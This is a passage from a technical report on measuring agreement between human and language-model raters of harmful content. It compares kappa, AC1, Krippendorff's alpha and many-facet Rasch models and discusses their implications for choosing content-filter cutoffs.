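Kappa can fall even if the raters are as careful as before. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) shows this with a simple model in which raters make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on both kinds of content. The table applies Gwet's formulas to two raters who are each right 95% of the time. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

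| Base rate of harm | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of A's blocks that B confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 66% |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 30% |

At a base rate of 2%, most of what each rater flags is harmless, as it was for the filter with a 5% false positive rate in the first section. Because the raters seldom make the same mistake, each allows most of what the other flags. Alpha falls in the same way as kappa. AC1 rises because its chance term shrinks as more of the ratings fall on one level.

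Test sets with a lot of harmful content therefore tend to give a higher kappa than the same raters would get on live traffic. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that quadratic weighted kappa can also shift with how common each level is. Quadratic weighted kappa is undefined if chance would produce no disagreement, as when both raters call everything safe.

### The dispute over chance

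Statisticians disagree about whether this fall is a flaw. Gwet (2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this paradoxical and expects such raters to have high reliability. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

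Gwet argues that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess only some of the time. Kappa's chance term treats every rating as a possible guess. AC1 instead estimates how often raters guessed from how evenly they used the two categories, and assumes that a guess leads to agreement half the time, so its chance term cannot exceed 0.5.

But equal use of the categories is weak evidence that raters are guessing. If half of the messages are harmful, two excellent raters will also use both categories equally. And Gwet's example looks less paradoxical if the rare category is "harmful". One rater would then have flagged two items and the other five, with no items in common, and an operator would be right to call that a failure.

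*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that any measure has trouble reaching high reliability in a very homogeneous population. If nearly everything is safe, raters have few real differences to detect. Vach and Gerke (2023) also examined whether AC1 can stand in for kappa. The two raters who each block 6% of messages at random, without reading them, show why it can't, since they have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.87.

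Krippendorff objects to Cohen's chance term for a different reason. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, so it can rise when those frequencies differ. At the medium cutoff in the first example, both raters block 20 messages and kappa is 0.50. If all 16 disagreements went the same way, A would block 28 messages and B only 12, yet kappa would rise slightly, to 0.52. Alpha, which treats raters as interchangeable, would stay at 0.50. Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007), propose alpha as the standard measure for content analysis.

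The coefficients can diverge widely on real harm ratings. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had people rate chatbots' responses to adversarial prompts on five levels of harm. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, alpha was 0.28 and AC2 was 0.96. The lowest level made up 89% of its ratings, so the prevalence effect probably explains part of the gap. Prevalence can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 81% of their ratings at the lowest level but had alphas of 0.94 and 0.36. Their AC2 values were almost the same, at 0.95 and 0.96. The raters of Claude's responses disagreed mostly about neighbouring levels, and such disagreements lower AC2 only slightly.

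Kappa and alpha are more informative than AC2 for choosing a cutoff, because the operator needs raters who can tell harmful content from harmless content, and AC2 can be high even when they can't. But Gwet is right that a low kappa doesn't prove the raters were careless, and kappas from samples with different base rates aren't directly comparable. When nearly all ratings fall at one level, there may be too few at the other levels for any coefficient to be informative. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one rated quality, even though raters agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. In such cases, collecting more ratings at the rarer levels would help more than changing the formula.

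### Verbal bands

Papers often describe these coefficients in words, usually using the bands Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. They still recommended them as a guide. Content analysts use a stricter convention for alpha, commonly wanting at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

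The bands also don't carry over from one coefficient to another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports two clinicians whose diagnoses of one personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the Landis and Koch bands for AC1. For the two raters who confirmed only two of each other's six blocks, the bands would label agreement "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, which was 0.91.

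## How far raters agree on harm severity

In recent studies, agreement coefficients for human ratings of harm range from about zero to above 0.9. Much of this spread comes from differences in the items rated, so one study's coefficient is a poor guide to the reliability of another set of labels.

Agreement on the *BingoGuard* test set is near the middle of the range. Yin and colleagues had six annotators label 200 responses, with at least three annotators for each. Ordinal alpha was 0.67, at the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Fleiss' kappa, which extends unweighted kappa to several raters, was 0.53. If the 200 responses had the same mix of levels as the whole test set, two annotators picked the same level for a response about 66% of the time.

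Agreement was higher in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), a study by researchers at the data company Appen. Seventeen trained annotators rated 2,904 chatbot responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), with an alpha of 0.799. The responses came from four chatbots answering prompts that professional testers had written to provoke harmful output. The 2026 follow-up by Ford and colleagues put the same prompts to newer versions of the chatbots. Alpha, calculated separately for each of the eight models, ranged from 0.28 to 0.94.

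Members of the public agreed far less when researchers asked for their own opinions. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The raters came in similar numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. They scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Overall reliability was 0.24. About 32 people rated each image, and on average only about 15 of them gave the most common score.

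Experts agreed no better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. For severity of harm, the one-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.186 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.27), and alpha was −0.001.

| Study | Raters | Items | Agreement on a five-point scale |
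|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 6, at least 3 per item | 200 responses written to fit severity levels | Ordinal alpha 0.67 |
| Van Doren and Ford | 17, about 16 per item | 2,904 responses to hostile prompts | Alpha 0.799 |
| Ford and colleagues | The same 17, plus 12 for the newer models | 5,808 responses, half of them from the earlier study | Alpha 0.28 to 0.94, depending on the model |
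| Rastogi and colleagues | 637, about 32 per item | 1,000 images with prompts, chosen for disagreement | Reliability 0.24 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists, all items | 360 responses about mental health | ICC 0.186, alpha −0.001 |

### How the choice of items changes agreement

If the items are similar, even small disagreements lower these coefficients. Suppose rater leniency and error together have a variance of 1. If the variance between items is 2, the one-rater ICC is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. If the variance between items is only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.20, although the raters are as consistent as before.

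The psychiatrists probably had this problem. On their severity scale, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. Their average ratings were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, so most of the responses must have been fairly harmless. The low ICC shows that the psychiatrists couldn't reliably rank such responses by severity, but they might still agree about a response that encouraged suicide.

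DIVE has low agreement partly because its images were selected for disagreement. They come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public collection of innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Each image had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from raters trained in safety policy. Rastogi and colleagues picked images with evenly split verdicts first and unanimous ones last. Images that all six people had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but only 5.5% of DIVE. A random sample of the collection would probably have produced a higher agreement coefficient.

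Yin and colleagues, by contrast, kept only responses that fit a level of their rubric. This removed many borderline cases, which should raise agreement. But they also left refusals out of the test set, which annotators would have found easy to rate.

### Plain refusals

Refusals such as "I can't help with that" can make raters look more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters each block 40 of 100 responses, and 30 of those blocks coincide. Their kappa is 0.58. If a researcher adds 200 plain refusals that both raters allow, kappa rises to 0.71, but each rater still blocks only 30 of the 40 responses the other blocked. Rare harm lowered kappa in the previous section because those raters also made mistakes on harmless content, which hardly ever happens with plain refusals.

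The ratings that Ford and colleagues collected fit this explanation:

| Model | Plain refusals | Rated very or extremely harmful | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 9% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 40% | 18% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | 20% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | 38% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 1% | 29% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
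| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 4% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 3% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | Under 1% | 5% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

The three models that refused most often have the three highest alphas. The two Pixtral models rarely refused, but their responses varied a lot in severity, which keeps alpha fairly high even though annotators picked the same level less than half the time. The Claude models and GPT-5 mostly gave harmless answers that weren't plain refusals. Annotators sometimes rated these answers as mildly harmful, and because so few responses were severe, these small disagreements lowered alpha but not AC2.

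Refusals may also inflate alpha more directly. The paper's disagreement charts show refusal as a separate level below "not at all harmful". If the alphas were calculated the same way, GPT-4o's 0.94 partly reflects agreement about what counts as a refusal. That agreement doesn't help in choosing a cutoff, because a filter would allow a response at either level.

The low agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses is more likely due to unclear refusals than to frequent ones. More than half of the disagreements about its responses were over whether a harmless response was a plain refusal or an answer. Van Doren and Ford attribute the low agreement to the model's high refusal rate, but this is hard to reconcile with the follow-up's counts, in which GPT-4o refused almost five times as often.

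The two papers also report different alphas for what appear to be the same 47,408 ratings. In the follow-up, alpha fell from 0.534 to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and rose from 0.818 to 0.936 for GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't explain why. The overall alpha of 0.799 is higher than the individual alphas for three of the four models because pooling mixes Claude's mostly harmless responses with Pixtral's often harmful ones.

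### Rubrics, training and where disagreements fall

Agreement was not higher in the studies with more detailed rubrics. Van Doren and Ford used one short description per level, such as "noticeable harm, but manageable with some effort or adjustment" for level 3, and got an alpha of about 0.8. Yin and colleagues used much more detailed rubrics and got only 0.67. The items differed too much between the studies to conclude that detail is useless. None of these studies gave the same items to raters with two different rubrics, which would be needed to measure the effect of detail.

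There is slightly better evidence that training helps. On average, about four of the five policy-trained raters gave the same verdict on an image in DIVE, even though the selection favoured images on which they had disagreed. Only about half of the untrained raters agreed on a score. This comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the trained raters chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" while the untrained raters chose between five levels of harm. Training can also lead raters to miss the same harms. Most of the trained raters often judged images involving bias to be safe when the larger and more diverse untrained group considered them harmful.

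The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. This left about 11 minutes for each of the eight scales, which included empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. Their ratings of harm severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, so they don't seem to have distinguished between the two. A correlation this high is worth checking for when collecting severity labels to use alongside a probability of harm.

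Across the eight models that Ford and colleagues tested, annotators disagreed most often over whether a response was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful". Those disagreements affect an operator who blocks everything from mild harm upward, but not one who blocks only very harmful content. For Pixtral 12B, however, more than a fifth of the disagreements were at the top of the scale, where they could affect even an operator with a lenient policy.

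### Error or difference in values

Researchers often average ratings because they assume disagreement is mostly error, caused by fatigue, misreading or a vague rubric. On that assumption, clearer rubrics and more raters should bring the labels closer to the truth. Jafari and colleagues reject this view for mental health, arguing that psychiatrists have different but defensible ideas of good care and that an average of their ratings may match nobody's judgement. Rastogi and colleagues also argue that a single label often hides valid interpretations.

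Adding raters makes the average more stable, whichever view is right. The ICC for severity rises from 0.186 for one psychiatrist to 0.41 for the mean of three, and it would reach 0.80 with 18. If the 0.24 for DIVE behaves like a one-rater ICC, the mean of 32 raters has a reliability of about 0.91. But this only means that another 32 people from the same population would produce a similar average. If half of that population considers an image completely harmful (4) and the other half considers it not harmful at all (0), a large panel will reliably average 2 even though nobody gave that score.

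The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly on "boundaries", the scale for whether a response explains the chatbot's limits and recommends professional help when needed. Rater A averaged 3.82 and Rater C 2.13, a gap of 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. But a constant gap between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha. If one rater always chose 4 and another always chose 2, their ratings of the same response would always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings would differ only half the time.

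The interviews explain this gap. Rater C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Neither psychiatrist was careless, and more raters wouldn't have changed either standard.

A better rubric might have reduced the disagreement. The existing one requires a "clear role statement" for a score of 4 but doesn't specify whether recommending a professional is enough. The researchers could have asked whether the response says it comes from an AI and, separately, whether it recommends professional help. Both raters would probably have given nearly the same answers. They would still have disagreed about whether a response is acceptable if it doesn't say it comes from an AI, but whoever writes the policy can decide that once instead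 of leaving each rater to decide it 360 times.

The evidence that differing values explain the raters' disagreement is weaker for severity. The largest gap between two psychiatrists' average severity ratings was about 0.8 points, less than half the gap for boundaries. Rater C was the strictest overall, yet gave the most favourable severity ratings, averaging 4.73. Jafari and colleagues take these ratings to mean that Rater C saw the most harm, but on their rubric a 5 means no harm. Rater C may reasonably have found most responses inadequate but not dangerous, or may have read the scale backwards, in which case the gap is an error.

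Some disagreement arose because the items didn't describe the user. One psychiatrist pointed out that raters have to picture the person receiving the response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two raters with identical values could disagree because one pictured a teenager living alone and the other an adult in treatment. Describing the user in each item would remove this source of disagreement.

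Seven of the ten responses that raters disagreed on most were about suicide and self-harm. On average, ratings deviated from the mean by 0.60 points for responses to suicidal users and 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Responses about hallucinations were just as divisive as those about suicide. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and how directive they want a chatbot to be. But these averages cover all eight scales, so they don't show that severity ratings in particular diverged most on suicide.

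With only three psychiatrists, one person's habits can also dominate the results. Each psychiatrist rated every response only once, so the study can't show how often they would contradict their own ratings. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is error.

DIVE is much better suited to testing whether background matters. When a woman and a man rated how harmful an image was to them, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. These differences are real but small, and the probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people judged how harmful others would find the image.

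Raters mostly didn't agree much better within their own demographic group than with outsiders, as they should have if values tied to these groups caused most of the disagreement. In groups defined by two characteristics, such as age and ethnicity, reliability ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 within the group and from 0.23 to 0.26 between its members and everyone else. The largest difference was among Black raters aged 18 to 27, at 0.33 within the group and 0.24 with others. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but these figures suggest that knowing someone's group does little to predict how they will rate an image. Either personal values that cut across the groups or error could still explain much of the remaining disagreement.

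Ford and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender, though with 29 annotators they could have detected only large effects. The annotators differed in leniency, however. According to the statistical model in the first of the two Appen papers, an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had about 1.9 times the odds of rating a response as harmful. If an average annotator had a 20% chance of calling a response harmful, a strict one would have a 33% chance and a lenient one 11%. These differences are consistent, but they may not reflect different values, since a rater can also consistently misunderstand a scale.

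The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries are good evidence that competent raters can apply different standards. There is much less evidence that differences in values explain most disagreement about severity.

### Consequences for a cutoff

If disagreement is mostly error, each item has one true level, and the tail probability expresses uncertainty about that level. More ratings will then push the tail probability towards 0 or 1. Extra ratings are most useful for items near the cutoff, where an error can change whether the filter blocks them.

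If disagreement comes from values, the tail probability is the share of some population that would rate the item at or above the cutoff. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists rate a response to a suicidal user as low (1) and 40% rate it as high (3). The average is 1.8, which rounds to medium. If the cutoff is high, a filter that uses the average allows the response, even though 40% of psychiatrists would block it. A filter that blocks anything with a tail probability above 0.3 would block it. Asking another hundred psychiatrists would confirm the 40% figure but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

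The operator then has to decide whose ratings count. Rastogi and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating panels of five raters. Of 450 images involving bias, all-South Asian, all-Latinx and all-Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else were likely to pass. That is about 6% of a set chosen to be contentious, so the share in ordinary traffic would probably be smaller. An operator whose users mostly belong to one of these groups would still miss some content those users consider harmful if it relied on a general panel.

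Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing experts whose approach suits the product. This is feasible for a crisis line but harder for a general chatbot with all kinds of users. They also recommend sending the most disputed items to human reviewers or treating them more cautiously, which makes sense whether the disagreement comes from unreliable labels or from a dispute over standards.

Operators can tell which kind of disagreement they have by asking the same raters to label some items again a few weeks later. Raters who contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other are mostly making errors. If they repeat their own ratings but still differ from one another, they are applying different standards, and the operator can clarify the rubric and test them again. If raters still disagree near the cutoff once everyone understands the rubric, the operator has to settle the difference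 as a matter of policy.

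## How raters and models differ in their use of the levels

Two raters can rank messages in the same order of harm, yet the same cutoff can block many more messages under one rater's scores than under the other's. For example, one might rate the worst five of ten messages as medium or higher, and the other only the worst two. A cutoff at medium would then block five messages using the first rater's scores and two using the second's. Real gaps can be wider. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which of 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. The most lenient person flagged 379 and the strictest 1,575.

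Agreement coefficients can fall when some raters are stricter than others, but they don't show who is stricter or by how much. Rasch models, which education researchers use to compare students when different examiners have marked their work, estimate both.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The version for several raters, called the many-facet Rasch model, has one term for each thing that affects a rating:

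log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left-hand side is the log-odds that a rater picks level k over the level just below it. The right-hand side has four terms:

- θ is the harm of the item.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. It takes a more hateful comment to get a "yes" to "Does this call for mass killing?" than to "Is this insulting?", so the first question has a higher δ.
- α is rater leniency, with higher values for more lenient raters.
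- τ_k is the step to level k. At the step, after allowing for the question and the rater, levels k−1 and k are equally likely.

All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Suppose an average rater is as likely to rate a message medium as low, so the log-odds of medium against low are 0. For a rater one logit more lenient, the log-odds are −1 and the odds are e^−1, or about 0.37 to 1. If this rater picks one of the two levels, the chance that it is medium is about 27%, compared with 50% for the average rater.

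The same shift applies at every step. In this invented example, a message has a harm of 1, the question has a difficulty of 0, and the steps are at −2, 0 and 2:

| Rater | Safe | Low | Medium | High | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (α = −1) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Average (α = 0) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Lenient (α = 1) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

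With a cutoff at medium and a probability threshold of 0.6, a filter that imitated the average rater would block this message, but one that imitated the lenient rater would allow it.

Some raters also avoid the ends of the scale, which can't be represented by a single leniency value. Suppose a message has a harm of 3 and two raters both have a leniency of 0, but one has steps at −2, 0 and 2 and the other at −4, 0 and 4. The first has a 99% chance of rating the message medium or above, and the second 96%. But the first has a 72% chance of rating it high, and the second only 26%. Researchers can account for this difference by estimating separate steps for each rater.

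Papers on Rasch models call α rater "severity", which is easy to misread on a harm scale. A rater with high "severity" tends to give low scores, which is strict when the scores measure quality but lenient when they measure harm. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) use "severity" to mean strictness in rating quality.

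### Separating harm from leniency

If two people each rate a different set of 50 messages, a lower average harm score from the first could mean that the first set was milder or that the first rater was more lenient. To separate these explanations, researchers need the two raters to score some of the same messages, or to be linked by a chain of other raters in which each shares some messages with the next.

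Adjusting for raters' leniency can change how systems rank. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI systems. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to strict raters having scored one of those two systems. But they fitted the adjustment model to each source separately, because a joint model didn't work, so the adjusted scores may not share a common zero point. They call their results a proof of concept, and the new ranking is weak evidence that the human-feedback systems were better.

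### Measuring Hate Speech

The largest application of the method to harmful content is described in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). The corpus contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, which 11,143 people rated through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was hate speech. The other questions covered its sentiment, whether it was respectful, whether it insulted, humiliated or dehumanized a group, whether it presented the group as inferior, whether it attacked or defended the group, and whether it called for violence or genocide. Most questions had five possible answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

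In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), each rater received 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that many people rated, and each of the other 20 went to four people. This overlap connected all the raters in a single network.

Software then found the values of θ, δ, α and τ that together best fitted all the answers. The value of θ is the comment's hate speech score. To see how the score adjusts for leniency, suppose half of a comment's raters answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question whose difficulty and step are both 0. If the raters' leniency is 0, the comment's score is 0. If they are all one logit more lenient, its score is 1, because only a more hateful comment would get a "yes" from half of them.

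The questions fell in a sensible order of difficulty, from sentiment (−2.62) through insult (−0.94) and dehumanization (0.61) to violence (2.22) and genocide (3.11). For example, a neutral remark about getting a job scored −0.50, a comment calling people cockroaches scored 1.51, and a call to deport or kill an ethnic group scored 2.69. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* suggests treating scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech and scores below −1 as supportive speech or counterspeech. Operators can put the cutoff anywhere else on the scale, which they can't do with a handful of levels.

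People may not be able to distinguish every level the researchers intended the finer scale to have. Kennedy and colleagues sorted the reference comments into levels beforehand, but the average scores for hostility and dehumanization were close together, as were those for violence and genocide. They suggested merging each pair.

Predicted scores are also much less precise than they look. The best language model that Kennedy and colleagues trained to predict the score from a comment's text had a typical error of 1.08 logits. If the errors follow a bell curve, a comment with a predicted score of 1.0 has about a 32% chance of having a true score below 0.5.

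Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters don't need to agree as long as each is consistent. A strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers, and the model accounts for that. The researchers removed raters whose answers were too erratic or too uniform, or who failed checks such as completion time, and kept 7,619 of the 11,143 raters.

### Language models as raters

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the same ten questions to language models. Nine models rated 5,990 comments from the corpus, and a wider set of 33 rated only 70 reference comments, each of which already had more than 200 human ratings. Several of these models now have successors. Each model rated each comment once, so the study can't show how much a model's ratings vary between runs.

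In one analysis, the researchers built a scale from the nine models' answers alone and compared it with the human scale. The two scales put comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But a rank correlation doesn't measure leniency or how far apart comments are on the scale, so it would be just as high if every model were two logits stricter.

The questions at the mild end had similar spacing on the human and model scales, but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were further apart on the models' scale. The models needed more extreme content than people did to give high answers to these questions.

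In another analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol kept the human scores and question difficulties fixed and estimated only the models' leniency and steps. All nine models were stricter than the median human rater. The last column below converts each model's leniency into a probability. It shows how likely the model is to pick the higher of two neighbouring answers when a human rater with the same steps and a leniency of 0 would pick it half the time.

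| Model | Leniency (logits) | Chance of the higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 78% |

More capable models tended to be more lenient, which put them closer to people. Across the wider set, leniency correlated at 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. This leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and models from the same company often differed considerably. An operator therefore can't infer a model's leniency from its capability or its maker.

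An overall leniency value also hides differences between questions. Relative to their overall leniency, all nine models were stricter on the question about hate speech, but they were generally more lenient on dehumanization, violence and genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanizing, but only 22% of the models did. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally while applying the general "hate speech" label more broadly, perhaps because of safety training.

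Putting the genocide question first and the sentiment question last also made most models more lenient, although the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable. The largest shift was for GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of picking the higher answer fell by a factor of 1.84 (0.61 logits), enough to turn an even chance into about 35%. This removed most of the model's difference from people, which suggests that part of a model's measured leniency comes from the prompt. Asking one question at a time changed most models by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax M2.5 went from −0.40 to −1.03.

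The models' leniency depended on which group a comment targeted. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and group, the model's leniency differed significantly from its usual level. All nine models were stricter about comments targeting Muslims, and most were stricter about comments targeting Jewish people. The models were generally more lenient about comments targeting gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models were generally more lenient and the less capable ones stricter. These results don't show whether the models or the human raters were biased, because the study measures the models against human scores. If the raters underestimated hatred of Muslims, for instance, an unbiased model would look too strict.

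### Disordered steps and merged levels

On a well-functioning scale, each step is higher than the one before, so every level is the most likely choice somewhere along the scale. Steps are disordered when a later one is lower than an earlier one. Suppose a scale has three levels (0, 1 and 2), with the step to level 1 at 1 and the step to level 2 at −1. The middle level then has at most a 16% chance of being chosen. If the two steps were swapped, its chance would peak at 58%.

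*Measuring Coping in Parents of Children with Disabilities* gives an example from a survey with four answers. "Moderately helpful" was not more likely than both adjacent answers at any point on the scale. The researchers merged it with "minimally helpful", and the remaining steps were then in order.

Sachdeva and Boudol found one disordered step each for the insult and status questions. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the steps showed no overall order. Yet the models mostly agreed with each other, as these figures for six of the questions show:

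| Question | Alpha, people | Alpha, language models | Steps in the models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.779 | 0.860 | In order |
| Insult | 0.724 | 0.842 | One disordered |
| Humiliation | 0.635 | 0.820 | In order |
| Dehumanization | 0.553 | 0.723 | No overall order |
| Violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | No overall order |
| Genocide | 0.640 | 0.547 | No overall order |

Models can agree closely even when the steps are disordered. If they almost always answer "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree" when asked whether a comment calls for violence, they can have high agreement while hardly using the three answers in between. An operator who saw only the alpha of 0.758 might wrongly conclude that all five answers were useful as separate levels.

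Human raters have this problem too. Measuring Hate Speech had already reduced the genocide question to two answers because people's steps were out of order. It did the same for the violence, dehumanization, status and hate speech questions to improve the scale. A comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't, so "agree" and "strongly agree" may express the rater's confidence more than the comment's severity.

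*The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) describes a disagreement among statisticians about whether disordered steps are a fault. According to raschmeas.info's *ordered categories disordered thresholds* (2014), Geoff Masters and others think disordered steps merely reveal a level that raters seldom use, while David Andrich considers them a sign that something is wrong with the data. In *Rasch sensitivity and Thurstone insensitivity to graded responses*, Andrich recommends merging the levels accordingly if people can work with only four of seven. The documentation for the Facets software, Winsteps' *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, treats the disorder as a problem only for users who need ratings to move smoothly through every level, and suggests that those users merge rare levels.

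The distance between cutoffs matters more for a filter. *Category, Step and Threshold* defines a second kind of boundary, the Thurstone threshold, as the point where an item is as likely to be at or above a level as below it (a tail probability of 0.5, in this report's terms). These boundaries are always in order, even when the steps aren't, but they can be very close together. In the three-level example, they are 0.37 logits apart when the steps are disordered, compared with 2.23 when the steps are in order. With disordered steps, moving the cutoff from level 1 to level 2 would therefore change the filter's decision on very few messages.

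Merging levels leaves fewer possible cutoffs, as in Azure's trimmed scale, so the operator should merge a rarely used level with a neighbour on the same side of the chosen cutoff. The operator should also check the merged scale on new ratings, because a merger that improves the fit on one sample may not improve it on another.

### When a model replaces human raters

If an operator chooses a cutoff from human ratings and then lets a language model do the rating, the same cutoff will block a different share of traffic. Suppose human raters would block 2% of traffic, and hate speech scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 logits, roughly as in Measuring Hate Speech. If each rater blocks everything above a fixed point, a model as strict as Claude Opus 4.6 would block about 3.5%, and one as strict as Llama 3.3 70B about 7.8%. All the additional blocks would be over-blocking by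 the human standard.

A model can also let through comments that people would block. This may happen if the policy blocks only comments that call for genocide and the model applies the genocide question more literally than people do. A correction based on overall leniency could make this worse. If the model was too strict on average, the operator would make it more lenient, even though it was already too lenient on the genocide question.

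Operators should therefore have people and the model rate the same items, particularly near the cutoff, and adjust the cutoff to match. They should repeat the check whenever they change the model or the prompt. The gap isn't inevitable, however. *Judging the Judges*, a study of essay marking, found that a language model's overall strictness was similar to a human expert's.

### Objections to the Rasch model

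The model assumes that harm varies along a single dimension. Cucco and colleagues used a related model that could find more than one, and it divided their ten raters into groups of six and four with different ideas of racism. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.60, and they disagreed most about political comments. No adjustment for leniency could reconcile the two sets of scores, because the groups ranked some comments differently. The study had only ten raters, all from similar backgrounds, so it can't show how common such divisions are.

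The model also assumes that leniency is a fixed amount added to every judgement, but the language models' leniency changed with the question and the target. People's leniency varies too. Cucco and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Measuring Hate Speech in which ratings differed systematically when a comment targeted the rater's own group. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) adds that the standard model treats all raters as equally consistent and all questions as equally good at separating items, which may be unrealistic.

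Researchers can relax these assumptions, but Kennedy and colleagues chose not to. If questions differ in how sharply they separate comments, one question may be harder than another for mild comments and easier for hateful ones, so the order of difficulty isn't fixed. The team wanted a scale that doesn't depend on which questions, comments or raters a study uses. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler model when it fits, but it doesn't make the model true where leniency clearly varies.

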